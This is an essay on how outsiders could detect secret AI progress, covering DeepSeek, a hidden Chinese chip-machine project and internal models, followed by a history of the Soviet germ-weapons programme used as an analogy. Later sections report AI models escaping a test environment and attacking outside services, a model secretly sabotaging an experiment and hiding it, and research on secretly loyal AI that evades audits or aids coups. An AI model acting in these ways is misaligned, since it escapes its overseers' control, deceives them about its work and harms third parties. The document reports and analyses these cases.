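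## DeepSeek, a secret chip machine and unreleased models: judging AI progress from outside

Nobody has built a superintelligence yet, so we don't know from experience which signs would come just before one. But several smaller advances since late 2024 have surprised outsiders, and we can now check what evidence they could have had beforehand.

### The DeepSeek surprise

DeepSeek is a Chinese AI company that the hedge fund High-Flyer set up in 2023. It released a language model called V3 in December 2024 and R1, a version of V3 trained to reason at length before answering, on 20 January 2025. R1 did about as well as OpenAI's o1 on many tests. According to Mint's *How spy agencies are experimenting with the newest AI models* (2025), Senator Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said the American intelligence agencies were "caught off guard". In the Hoover Institution's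 *China's AI Breakthrough*, the political scientist Amy Zegart recalled that Washington had thought the United States was "really far ahead" in large language models.

What the agencies knew is less clear, since much of their work is classified. The Cipher Brief's *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*, an opinion article, cites reports that some Pentagon employees were using DeepSeek's chatbot as early as autumn 2024. But senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations said the models had surprised them, so if anyone in the agencies understood what was coming, the warning probably didn't reach those officials.

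DeepSeek had hidden very little. Chinese media had profiled the company since 2023, and the research firm SemiAnalysis had written about it for months. Fist told a House subcommittee that DeepSeek's research was public and that everyone knew it relied on American chips (*Written Testimony of Tim Fist*, 2025). Even so, officials had no analysis of their own when the models came out, and their first reaction was based on DeepSeek's own claims. Fist compared this to Huawei's 2023 release of a phone with an advanced Chinese-made chip, which also surprised Washington.

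Some clues that look obvious now would have been weak at the time. The Cipher Brief mentions DeepSeek's "massive" office of 1,950 square metres and a home-city programme that refunds AI developers up to 250 million yuan (about $34 million) a year for compute. Plenty of Chinese companies that never built a leading model would have fitted that description. The research papers were a much better clue, but only to a reader who could tell which methods mattered. Most such readers worked in industry, and intelligence staff had to clear what The Cipher Brief calls "onerous bureaucratic hurdles" before contacting American companies.

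### What the published costs covered

The number that caused the most alarm was DeepSeek's cost of training V3. DeepSeek (2024) calculated it from the time its chips had spent on the work and an assumed rental price of $2 an hour:

2.788 million chip-hours × $2 = $5.576 million.

DeepSeek used 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, a version of the H100 made to comply with American export rules. The main part of the training took 2.664 million chip-hours, or about 54 days with all the chips running. The report stated plainly that the total excluded earlier research and experiments, but many people took that total as the cost of building the model.

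Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek Debates*, compared this to quoting one item on a bill of materials as the cost of the whole product. They estimated that DeepSeek and High-Flyer shared around 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, in several locations, and that the servers cost about $1.6 billion. If so, V3's training run used only about 4% of the chips. The rest could be used for experiments, serving users or the hedge fund's work. One of V3's key methods had taken a team several months to develop. Outsiders could not confirm the estimate of 50,000, and many of those chips were less suited to training than the H100.

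DeepSeek did not disclose the cost of turning V3 into R1 until September 2025, when it gave a figure of $294,000 on 512 H800 chips, according to CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* notes that this was on top of the roughly $6 million for V3. At $2 per chip-hour, $294,000 pays for 147,000 chip-hours, or about 12 days on 512 chips. Patel and colleagues had suspected in January that DeepSeek deliberately left R1's compute out of its first paper because the true figure would have shown how many chips it had. The disclosed figure was small, but it doesn't establish how much other computing went into R1.

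An H800 computes as fast as an H100, so the 2,048 used to train V3 would have drawn about 2 megawatts, well below the 10 megawatts at which satellites start to find data centres reliably. The last step, from V3 to R1, would have needed about half a megawatt for less than two weeks. A satellite might have found the larger sites where DeepSeek did its experiments, but nothing about them would have changed when R1 was nearly ready.

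### Why counting chips understated DeepSeek's progress

American export controls rested partly on the assumption that a leading AI model needs an enormous amount of the newest hardware. According to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*, DeepSeek's R1 seemed to contradict that assumption. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares an other DeepSeek model, V3, with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Meta used 30.84 million chip-hours on Llama, running H100s, while DeepSeek used 2.788 million on V3, which performed as well or better. Meta had used eleven times as many chip-hours, so anyone who judged the two models by that measure would have thought DeepSeek was far behind.

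Much of the saving came from the design. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them to process each piece of text, so it needs far less computing than its size suggests. DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic at lower precision, which is faster.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, thought that none of this broke with the trend. As BGR reported, Amodei called V3 "an expected point on an ongoing cost reduction curve" and said the new thing was that a Chinese company had got there first. The trend explains a good deal, but maybe not everything. Fist judged V3 roughly equal to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had reportedly finished training eight months earlier, and put V3's cost at about a tenth of that of comparable American models from that time. Patel and colleagues cite estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of four a year,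 or perhaps ten. Over eight months that comes to

4^(8/12) ≈ 2.5, or 10^(8/12) ≈ 4.6.

So an analyst who applied the trend correctly would still have expected V3 to cost two to four times as much as it did. But the American costs are rough estimates, and an error in them could explain part of the difference.

R1 was even harder to predict because it used a new method. OpenAI had announced o1 in September 2024, and DeepSeek matched it on many tests about four months later, half of V3's lag. Patel and colleagues explain that reasoning training was so new that a developer could make large gains with little compute. They expected the lag to grow again once the leaders learned to use more compute for it. A government that assumes its rival is always eight months behind is therefore most likely to be wrong just after somebody discovers a better method.

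Chip counts still give an outsider some idea of how fast a developer can move. In an interview with the Carnegie Endowment (2025), Sam Winter-Levy said that DeepSeek would still have benefited from more chips, because they allow a developer to run more experiments and generate more data. DeepSeek's chief executive called the shortage of chips its main obstacle.

### The secret machine in Shenzhen

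DeepSeek was easy to judge from outside because it published its methods and then gave its models away. A Chinese project to build an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine is a better test because the state kept it secret. These machines print the circuits of the most advanced chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them commercially, and it has never sold one to a customer in China.

Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) revealed that a team in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a working prototype chip machine in early 2025. Semafor's *China advances on its AI 'Manhattan Project'* (2025) dates the story to 17 December, so the public learned of the machine roughly nine to eleven months after it was finished. In April, after the prototype was complete, ASML's chief executive had said that China would need "many, many years"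 to develop the technology. Intelligence agencies may have known earlier, but if so they did not disclose it.

The machine became public because people with knowledge of the project talked to Reuters, which relied mainly on two of them, while others confirmed parts of the story. They described elaborate precautions. Former ASML engineers worked under false names and carried matching identity cards. Huawei, which helped coordinate the work, kept its teams apart so that none knew what the others were doing, and staff on chip projects often slept at work during the week. The wider effort involved thousands of engineers and had been running for six years when the story appeared.

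The chip machine project had also left public traces. A team in Shanghai under Lin Nan, formerly ASML's head of light source technology, filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months. In March 2025 a Changchun institute that had helped get the prototype working advertised "uncapped" salaries for lithography researchers. Huawei's recruiters had been approaching ASML employees in the Netherlands since at least 2020. But China had never concealed that it wanted to make its own advanced chips, and it would have filed patents and hired engineers whether the machine was working or ten years away.

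Even people who know about the prototype find it hard to say how close China is to using it. The machine produces the extreme ultraviolet light it needs but had not made a working chip when Reuters reported on it. The government's target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. ASML built its first prototype in 2001 and took 18 years to get from there to commercially available chips. At that pace, China would get there in 2043, but Jeff Koch, an analyst and former ASML engineer, told Reuters that China has the advantage of not starting from zero. Judging China's progress by ASML's would be similar to the mistake American analysts made before 1949, when they estimated Soviet progress towards an atomic bomb from their own country's.

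If the machine eventually works, it will also make hidden AI projects harder to detect. Outsiders can estimate how many chips China has partly because many come from foreign companies that publish their sales. They would know much less about chips from a secret factory.

### Results from models that nobody outside can use

AI companies now use models internally that outsiders cannot test, so the first public evidence of a new ability is often an announcement by the company. On 10 August 2026, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* disclosed that an unreleased version of its model Claude had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that was then unproved, but had improved a longstanding bound on how many of the numbers the hypothesis concerns satisfy it. The result was an unplanned by-product of what the company called "an unreasonable challenge",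 which a member of staff had set the model.

On 16 October 2026, an internal Claude model found the central idea of a new algorithm for 3-SAT without human input. 3-SAT is a logic problem that computer scientists had long used as a standard example of a hard problem. Anthropic published the algorithm before the end of the month, so outsiders learned of it at most 15 days later.

That delay is short because Anthropic wanted people to know. It is also a minimum, because it starts when the model found the algorithm, and the model may have been able to find it for some time before anyone asked. If a company can be surprised by its own model, a spy there could easily underestimate what the model can do.

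A government secretly building a superintelligence would have no customers or investors to impress, so it could keep all its results to itself. Outsiders would learn nothing from its silence, since it would be silent whether its models were brilliant or mediocre. At best, they could guess how far behind or ahead the project might be by looking at what companies that work openly have achieved. That guess can quickly go out of date, as DeepSeek's R1 shows.

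Accidents can also reveal an unreleased model. The Institute for Progress (IFP), the American think tank where Fist works, says that in July 2026 several copies of unreleased OpenAI models escaped a closed test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. IFP notes that neither California's nor New York's AI transparency law would have required OpenAI to disclose this. But the victims of an attack may notice it and trace its source. A careful builder could reduce that risk by keeping its models off the internet, though OpenAI had presumably thought its test environment was closed.

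### Possible signs that a project is nearly finished

An August 2026 IFP report lists measurements that would help outsiders follow the automation of AI research, such as how a company divides its compute and how often humans check the AI's work. Nearly all of them have to be made inside the company. People without access have to rely on effects visible from outside, all of which have innocent explanations.

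**Compute moves from customers to research.** A developer whose AI can do useful research has a reason to give it more chips, even at customers' expense. Suppose a company with 100,000 H100-equivalents cuts the share that serves customers from 60% to 30%. Its research compute rises from 40,000 to 70,000 without any new construction that satellites could detect. Customers might notice tighter limits, higher prices or postponed products, but they would notice the same things if the company were training an ordinary new model or if demand had outgrown its supply of chips. This sign is stronger evidence than most because the company gives up revenue when it moves the chips. A state project with no customers wouldn't show this sign unless the state took over chips from a commercial company.

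**Researchers stop publishing.** In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British physicists no longer published on nuclear fission, and warned Stalin that they must be working on a bomb. He was right, and their silence was a good sign because they had published freely until shortly before. It is a weaker sign for AI companies, which mostly stopped publishing years ago, usually because of competition. OpenAI published details of GPT-3's design and training in 2020, and Google published detailed research on how models improve with scale in 2022. IFP describes the industry's disclosure since then as minimal. Individual researchers who suddenly vanish from conferences and journals might still be a useful clue, especially if several of them worked on the same problem, but they might also have joined a company that forbids them to publish. DeepSeek's founder largely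 disappeared from public view after January 2025, which could mean secret work or a dislike of attention.

**Security gets tighter.** A government that expected to have a superintelligence within months would probably guard it closely. But the engineers in Shenzhen were using false names when their government's target date for making a chip with their machine was still three years away. Security depends on how much the builder fears spies, which can be a lot from the first day. Security is also likely to rise everywhere, because IFP and others are urging American companies to protect their models from theft. A sudden change at one site would be more informative to an outsider than a high level of security, though a recent theft could explain it equally well.

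**AI does more of the research.** This is the most direct sign, because a project whose AI does nearly all the research could speed up a great deal. It is also hard to see from outside. A falling number of researchers might suggest it, but DeepSeek had only about 150 employees when it released R1, and its models were not doing the research. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, the report of a July 2025 workshop, records that experts also disagree about what the sign means. Some took the use of AI in research as evidence of rapid acceleration to come, while others saw a mundane extension of existing software tools.

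Public tests may not show in time whether AI progress is speeding up. As of August 2026, according to IFP, Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent speed-up, although Anthropic's own tests suggested that its newest models had started a steeper trend. Two months later METR, with access to Anthropic's internal data, found that the pace of progress there had roughly doubled. The three used different measures, so their results don't strictly contradict one another. But Epoch AI could test only models it had access to, and an acceleration inside a company may take months to reach those. A covert project would have no public models to test, and even a stolen model might score below its true ability.

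**Somebody does something that seemed impossible.** A cyberattack far beyond the ability of any known group, or a burst of patents from an obscure institute, might come from a secret AI. Such a feat can take very little computing. In July 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude, which had earlier found only mistakes in encryption software, could now find mathematical flaws in the encryption methods. One flaw was in HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures. According to *Notes on the Anthropic cryptographic blogpost*, finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and $100,000, and the person running the experiment had no particularly relevant expertise in cryptography. A government that found such a flaw in an encryption method its rivals used could secretly read their messages for years.

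If a feat becomes public, outsiders still have to rule out talented humans, stolen tools and AI models that anybody can buy. Ruling out public models keeps getting harder. IFP reports that AI's ability in cyberattacks doubles about every five months, so an attack that only a secret model could carry out in January might be possible with a public one by the autumn. IFP also expected that by the end of 2026 Chinese organisations would be able to use models as capable as Claude Mythos, Anthropic's advanced model for finding software flaws among other things, which would make an attack at that level poor evidence of a secret project.

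Several of these signs together would be more worrying than any one alone, but they may share an innocent cause. A company that has just caught a spy may respond by tightening security, forbidding its researchers to publish and moving its best work to a separate site. Counting these as three independent signs would be a mistake, like counting a data centre's cooling and its power line separately. A shift in compute and an unexplained scientific result are less likely to share an innocent cause, so together they would be stronger evidence of a secret project.

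### No agreed finishing line

A lithography machine is finished when it can make good chips in quantity, and Reuters' sources could say exactly which steps remained. No such list exists for superintelligence. It is usually defined as AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual work, which doesn't specify how large the margin must be or which kinds of work can be left out. Two governments with the same complete test results could disagree about whether a project was finished, let alone whether it was close.

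IFP warns that AI may improve quickly at tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as mathematics, without improving as much at messy tasks that have no clear right answer. Even if a model found a new algorithm in an afternoon, nobody would know whether it could run a company or plan a war well until somebody tried it on those tasks.

Some people use full automation of AI research as an earlier and clearer threshold. IFP reports that leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic expected it by 2028, while METR's simple forecast was that AI would do over 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. This threshold is still ambiguous, because a project could automate nearly every task and still depend on a few people to choose which experiments to run. IFP also says that full automation might only maintain the current rate of progress, and that a lack of data could hold it back. In either case, a government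 that discovered a fully automated laboratory would be right to worry but might still have years to act. IFP wants American officials and companies to agree in advance on thresholds for dangerous automation, and says they have not yet done so.

### How automation could shorten the detection window

If automation does speed up research, the last part of a project could be over before outsiders hear about it. Suppose a project still has 30 months of work to do at the pace of human researchers. The time left is then

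time left = remaining work ÷ speed-up.

The project would take 15 months at twice the human pace, six months at five times, and three months at ten times. The news from Shenzhen took about ten months to reach the public. With the same delay, outsiders would learn of the project five months before it finished if it ran at twice the human pace, and four months after it finished if it ran at five times. The project's length and pace are invented, and the pace would probably change along the way. Cotra and Piper made an older version of this argument in *Continuous doesn't mean slow*. They reasoned that a laboratory whose AI could fully replace its staff could multiply its workforce by 100,000 and might reach vastly superhuman AI in under a year.

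Members of a workforce 100,000 times larger would compete for the same chips to run their experiments, so they would not work 100,000 times as fast. But this limit does little to help outsiders detect a project that already has enough compute. Outsiders could watch Huawei's campus at Horinger being built for about 20 months, but a project that speeds up inside finished buildings needs no new land, cranes or cooling towers. DeepSeek's step from V3 to R1 suggests that an important advance may take only a few days of computing. The physical signs would come early, when the project still looked like any other large data centre, and there might be none near the end.

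A watcher could partly make up for this by deciding in advance what it would do about each sign. If a government needs three months to agree that a project is dangerous, it has to start the discussion before the first good evidence arrives. Deciding early leads to more false alarms, since the early signs are the weakest.

### What the Institute for Progress proposes

Several of the 23 recommendations in IFP's report to the American government and industry would help outsiders judge how close a project is to completion. IFP recommends that AI companies voluntarily publish how much of their research AI does, how often people review it, how they divide their compute, and how far their internal models are ahead of the public ones. It also recommends that Congress require companies to disclose how they manage the risks of automated research, require them to report incidents, and protect employees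 who report dangers. The report discusses the AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill introduced in June 2026 that would require a report when an internal model shows, unprompted, that it can substantially speed up AI research.

Disclosures by American companies could help to detect a secret superintelligence project by showing analysts what an acceleration looks like, even though a government hiding such a project will not disclose its own figures. If five companies published their figures from before and after their research sped up, analysts could check whether staffing, prices or electricity use had changed at the same time, which they now have to guess. They could then look for the same changes elsewhere.

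Another objection is that China would read the figures too. IFP thinks this is manageable because the leading companies in both countries probably know most of the general science already, and its proposal would let companies withhold recent breakthroughs. That seems reasonable for commercial secrets, but it makes the disclosures less useful as a warning, because recent breakthroughs are what would invalidate older estimates of how close a project is to superintelligence.

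To detect foreign projects, IFP wants the CIA, the National Security Agency and the FBI to collect more intelligence on Chinese AI executives, leading researchers, regulators, laboratory computer systems and chip companies, and to bring this work together in one organisation. Analysts across the agencies would see all the raw material, and private AI specialists would help them interpret it. The proposal suits the DeepSeek case, where the agencies seem to have lacked understanding more than information. But the more people see a spy's raw reports, the more likely one of them is to expose the spy.

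IFP also recommends that the agencies develop ways to monitor foreign compute without the other side's consent. They would combine satellite and infrared images, records of chip sales, intercepted messages and human sources to find out where rivals keep large amounts of compute and what they use it for. IFP compares this to how American intelligence tracks fissile material in support of the IAEA. It argues that an agreement to limit AI is worth little if one side has large undeclared data centres. It also argues that governments may want such an agreement before the technology for checking it is ready, since by a generous count barely 50 people in the world work on that technology.

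The nuclear comparison works better for finding compute than for learning what it is used for, because AI chips have many more innocent uses than weapons-grade uranium. Infrared images can show that the chips are running, but to learn what they are running, the agencies would need an intercepted message or a person inside. Even that person might not know. The Shenzhen project kept many of its people from knowing what the team next door was doing.

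## The Soviet germ-weapons programme: hostile work inside ordinary laboratories

From the early 1970s until at least 1992, the Soviet Union and then Russia ran the world's largest germ-weapons programme, much of it inside institutes that claimed to do civilian research. Drug companies use many of the same microbes, fermenters and safety equipment, so an outsider who found one of these institutes still had to work out what it was for. Anyone who finds a large AI project will face the same problem, because the same chips and model can be used for medicine or for an attack.

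### A weapons programme with a civilian front

President Nixon ended the American germ-weapons programme in November 1969, and Britain proposed a treaty to ban such weapons everywhere. American and Soviet negotiators deleted two parts of the British draft, a ban on research and a provision for inspecting sites (Leitenberg 2014, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*). The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972. A few months earlier, the Soviet leadership had approved a massive expansion of its own programme.

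The Soviet Union hid much of the new work in Biopreparat, a nominally civilian biotechnology organisation set up in 1973 and 1974. Davis's *Nuclear blindness* (1999) estimated that Biopreparat had 52 sites and at least 50,000 employees at its height, and that civilian work never made up much more than 15% of the activity at any site. About 15,000 more people worked in the Defence Ministry's own germ laboratories. Leitenberg and Zilinskas (2012) describe a secret programme inside Biopreparat, code-named Ferment, to engineer strains of germs that had never existed in nature. Their history draws on Central Committee papers and interviews with Soviet scientists.

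Much of the danger lay in spare production capacity. According to Leitenberg, at least seven or eight plants could together have begun making thousands of tons of germ agents within a year of being ordered to. An inspector who visited one of them in peacetime might have found no weapons.

Historians still do not know what the Soviet leaders meant to do with these weapons. Leitenberg found no evidence of a germ warhead for long-range missiles, and points out that Soviet bombers carrying germs could not have reached the United States beyond Alaska. He therefore thinks the targets would have been in Europe and China. Davis wrote that missiles with plague warheads were ready for launch before 1985, which would suggest a plan to attack American cities. Experts disagree even decades later, with some of the Communist Party's papers open, so a government is unlikely to learn a rival's exact intentions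 while the project is running.

The Soviets may also have seen their programme as an answer to an American one. Davis says they did not believe the United States would be foolish enough to give up its germ weapons. Until mid-1971, American agencies encouraged this suspicion by using a double agent to pass on false messages about a secret American programme. Leitenberg concluded from interviews with Soviet officials that the messages did not affect the decision to break the treaty. Soviet intelligence apparently never found out where the imaginary programme was supposed to be.

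Western governments made the opposite mistake after 1972, when they closed intelligence desks and moved or retired the people who understood germ weapons. Davis recalls that in 1979 a senior British official still called the threat "nebulous".

### The anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979, anthrax killed at least 68 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) traces the American response through declassified documents. The first public report appeared that October in a Russian émigré newspaper in Frankfurt. The CIA considered an accident at a germ-weapons institute possible but thought the evidence insufficient. When more details emerged in early 1980, analysts went back to satellite images and intercepted messages from the previous spring, collected before anyone knew to look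 for signs of an accident. They found evidence of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around a military site called Compound 19, and of a visit to the city by the defence minister.

The Soviet government said people had eaten meat from infected animals. This cover story was plausible because anthrax occurs naturally in the region and vets had reported animal deaths before doctors reported human ones. American analysts thought most victims had inhaled spores from the compound. But people kept dying for nearly two months, which seemed too long for inhaled anthrax, so the analysts supposed that some had also eaten contaminated meat. The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, to review the evidence. He saw no sign of the intestinal anthrax that contaminated meat would cause, and began to doubt the agency's sources. An American professor who was living in Sverdlovsk that April had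 noticed nothing unusual.

In April 1988 Soviet health officials toured the United States with a detailed version of the meat story, and Meselson called it "completely plausible and consistent" with what scientists knew about anthrax. Einsel (1988), a senior American intelligence officer, granted in the memorandum *Soviet Explanations of 1979 Anthrax Outbreak* that the story was plausible, but pointed out that two thirds of the victims were male, nearly all were adults, and no household had more than one case. Families usually share their meat, so this pattern looked more like an accident near a workplace. The American account had faults too. A Defense Intelligence Agency pamphlet attached to the memorandum repeated reports of hundreds of deaths and 1,000 or more cases, far more than investigators later confirmed.

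Outsiders could not check until after the Soviet Union had collapsed. In February 1992 President Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk in 1979, told President Bush that a military accident had caused the outbreak. Meselson took a team to the city that June and again in 1993. Autopsy slides showed damage typical of inhaled anthrax. The team also learned of forgotten studies from the 1950s in which the disease took weeks to appear, so the accident alone could explain why the deaths had continued for so long. *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994) showed that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone running south from the military site, in line with the wind shortly before the outbreak, and that livestock had died farther along the same line.

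The map showed where the anthrax came from, but not why the army had it. The convention allows research into defences such as vaccines, which requires small amounts of dangerous germs. Meselson estimated that less than a gram had escaped, an amount that a defensive laboratory might hold. American specialists thought that pounds must have escaped, which would point to a weapons plant. This disagreement continued after the source of the outbreak was clear. The best evidence of the army's purpose came from people who had worked in the programme, who said that maintenance staff had failed to replace a filter at a plant that produced anthrax.

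### What the defectors changed

In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. Kelly (2002), in the *Verification Yearbook*, says that Britain and the United States had already collected an "impressive catalogue" of intelligence on the programme by the mid-1980s. But only Pasechnik's account was credible and detailed enough to make their leaders confront Mikhail Gorbachev, which they did quietly. According to Zilinskas, no newspaper identified Pasechnik until 1994, when many people outside the security services first heard of the programme.

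*Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) publishes internal papers that record how Soviet officials reacted. In December 1989 they decided to keep the meat story. In January the foreign ministry suggested exchanging some information with the Americans, but it gave way when the defence minister objected that this would contradict all earlier claims that the country had never had germ weapons. The British and American ambassadors delivered a formal protest on 14 May 1990. The next day the Politburo member responsible for the arms industry sent Gorbachev a selective account of the programme. Hoffman concludes from this account that officials lied to one another and to their president as well as to the world.

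Leitenberg is harder on Gorbachev. He says Gorbachev certainly knew that an illegal programme existed and repeatedly denied it to Bush and Margaret Thatcher. Either way, a spy who copied the president's mail would have learned that the programme existed, but would also have passed on its managers' misleading description of it. Intercepting what a leader reads is less useful if officials are hiding things from the leader.

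Kanatjan Alibekov, better known as Ken Alibek, defected to the United States in 1992. As a deputy director of Biopreparat, he knew more about the whole organisation than Pasechnik, who had run one institute. He had also helped host visiting Western inspectors, and could confirm that the Soviet hosts had deceived them.

### What the inspectors saw

Kelly, a British microbiologist, was the only person to take part in every visit. The first team, of British and American specialists, toured four Biopreparat institutes in January 1991. They had chosen institutes that Pasechnik knew well, but negotiating the terms had taken so long that the institutes' staff had time to clean up and prepare cover stories.

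At Obolensk, near Moscow, the hosts cited quarantine rules to keep the visitors out of the plague laboratories and some of the chambers for testing clouds of germs. At Koltsovo, in Siberia, technical staff admitted working on smallpox, but senior officials then contradicted them. At Pasechnik's old institute, the hosts said the particle-milling machines were for grinding salt.

In September 1992 Britain, the United States and Russia agreed on further visits, with Russia accepting inspections of any non-military site at short notice. Teams visited four more sites in 1993 and 1994, including Obolensk again. They found large production lines in hardened buildings, test chambers, space for weapons-filling lines, and safety equipment well beyond what the current work needed. A drug company would have had little reason to build these. Kelly says the visits never produced a "smoking gun", but they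 confirmed that Pasechnik had been accurate about the sites the teams could see, which made his account of the others more believable.

The hosts also limited where the teams could go. Two of the sites shared their grounds with other suspicious organisations, but Russia defined each site by its legal owner, so permission to visit one did not cover its neighbours. The Defence Ministry's laboratories stayed closed throughout. The Russians demanded return visits and pointed to derelict bunkers from the old American programme as evidence that the United States had kept a weapons capability in reserve. They also visited two sites belonging to the drug company Pfizer, which agreed only after the American vice-president intervened.

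Leitenberg blames Russian negotiators for the failure of the talks between 1993 and 1996. Kelly also blames Russia for refusing to give a full account of its work, but thinks all three countries lacked the will to continue. The last letter, from the Russian foreign minister in April 1996, went unanswered. American and European aid later brought outsiders into the Biopreparat and agriculture ministry institutes, and Leitenberg was satisfied that these had turned to civilian work. In 2014 the three main military laboratories were still closed to outsiders, and he wrote that there was no way to know whether they continued a weapons programme.

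### What would show that an AI project is hostile

The inspectors learned most from things that did not fit the official story, such as a chamber for testing explosions that spread germs. An AI project would have less equipment of this kind, and its builders could change a finished model's task by giving it a new instruction. The project, like the idle Soviet plants, might contain nothing hostile until someone gave the order.

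An openDemocracy article on the germ-weapons treaty points out that secret military research proves little by itself, because a country may study germs to defend against them. The same is true of secret research on AI that can attack computer networks.

One better clue would be which systems the model practises on. A defensive project would mostly use copies of its own country's power grids and military networks, while a project preparing an attack would need copies of its rival's. Another would be whether the project gets the flaws it finds repaired or keeps them secret for use in an attack. Neither clue is conclusive, because both countries may use the same commercial software, and a government planning a war would also repair its own systems first. Orders that name a foreign target, or a timetable linking the AI to other military preparations, would be much stronger evidence, but outsiders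 would need an insider or an intercepted document to learn of them.

Harmful behaviour by an AI may not be evidence of what its builders wanted. Anthropic found test transcripts in which models secretly sabotaged AI research because they objected to the experiment. In one, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced part of an experiment with zeros, let the run appear successful, and admitted it only when asked directly. When OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, nobody at the company had ordered them to. If a state's secret AI attacked a foreign ministry without orders, the victims could easily mistake the accident for an act of war.

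The builder's reaction might help to tell an accident from an attack. A government that had lost control of its AI would have reason to shut machines down, disconnect its sites and perhaps warn the victims, even if that set the project back. But it might be too embarrassed or frightened to admit anything. The Soviet government lied about an accident that killed its own citizens, so a cover-up would not prove that an AI incident was an attack.

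A rough calculation shows how little secrecy reveals about malice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government thinks a project is equally likely to be hostile or defensive, and that builders hide 95% of hostile projects and 80% of defensive ones. Learning that the project is secret raises the chance that it is hostile only to

0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.80) ≈ 54%.

If the builder is open about it, the chance falls to 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.20) = 20%. Openness is therefore more informative than secrecy, although a builder who knows this may fake openness, as Biopreparat's hosts did for the inspectors. A specific lie, such as the salt-grinding story, is more informative than silence because it narrows down what the builder wants to hide. But evasion can also hide weakness, as Saddam Hussein's partly did before 2003.

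### Loyalty to one person

A project can also have a purpose that most of its own government does not know about. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought studied this possibility in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). People who seize power have always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, some of whom may refuse. A leader whose AI could do the work of soldiers and officials would need far fewer of them. The study warns about AI that openly obeys one leader, AI with a hidden loyalty, and a small group keeping the most capable systems to itself. A secretly loyal AI that helped build its successors might pass its loyalty on to them.

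*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (2026) defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances a particular person's, company's or state's interests without its operators, auditors or users knowing. *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, a summary of related work, distinguishes narrow loyalties from broad ones. A narrowly loyal model takes a fixed action when it meets a particular trigger. A broadly loyal model would look for chances to help its master in everything it did, and decide for itself how to do it. Researchers have built narrowly loyal models, but they don't yet know whether anyone can build a broadly loyal one with current methods.

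The agenda's example from a public model is xAI's Grok 4. In July 2025 users found that it looked up Elon Musk's stated views before answering some political questions. xAI said that this was unintended and that it came from the model's information about its own origins.

Asking a model about its loyalties does not work well. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 test models with hidden behaviours, including loyalties to particular countries, that the models do not confess to when asked. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports that auditors who could only question a model from outside rarely found a loyalty to a politician, and did somewhat better when they knew which politician to suspect. Questioning such a model is about as reliable as asking the Soviet foreign minister about germ weapons. (In August 1990 his prepared answer was "We have no biological weapons.")

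These experiments also gave the auditors a model to test, which a rival government would not normally have. *Secretly loyal AIs* notes that a loyalty can stay hidden simply because evaluators cannot get the information they need. Outsiders might learn more by finding out who writes the model's instructions, whether one person can change them alone, and whether anyone independent of that person tests the result. A system that only the president's office may alter would make a coup easier, whether or not it was meant for one.

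A hidden loyalty also makes a government's assurances less reliable. Ministers might sincerely promise that their AI is defensive while it serves a general or a company director who has other plans. Gorbachev's officials misled him about laboratories he was supposed to control, and a model's training is probably easier to hide from a president than a factory is.

### How much insiders can reveal

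Since purpose depends so much on orders and intentions, people are likely to remain the best source on it. In *Espionage in Our AI Future*, an article in the CIA's journal, Mulligan (2026), a RAND researcher and former CIA officer, argues that AI will make human sources more valuable. Mulligan reasons that AI will make satellite analysis and similar work cheap for everyone, so secrets from people will give a government more of an advantage over its rivals. If a state also hid its important telephone calls among ten times as many fakes, interception alone would be nearly useless, but an insider might know which calls were real. Mulligan lists leaders' intentions among the things that only human sources may be able to reveal.

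Mulligan also expects some AI staff to be unusually open to an approach, because they are troubled by their own work. They might respond to a promise to develop AI carefully, but not to an appeal to beat a rival country. Intelligence officers would need enough training to recognise what such a person could tell them, though, and he doubts that many would notice a chance remark about the machines that print advanced chips.

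Spying will become harder too. A security service can use AI to search years of camera footage for a meeting between an officer and a source. An impostor can use a language model to invent a convincing career in a secret laboratory, with supporting documents and photographs. Even without AI, one defector's invented story about mobile germ laboratories misled American intelligence before the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

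Pasechnik's case suggests how to test a source. The inspectors checked his account against the places they could visit before relying on it for the rest. A defector from an AI project could describe a building's layout or the date a data hall was switched on, and analysts could compare this with satellite images. This would only be a useful test if the source could not have taken the details from public images. Even then, a source who described the cooling system correctly might be wrong, or lying, about any war plan.

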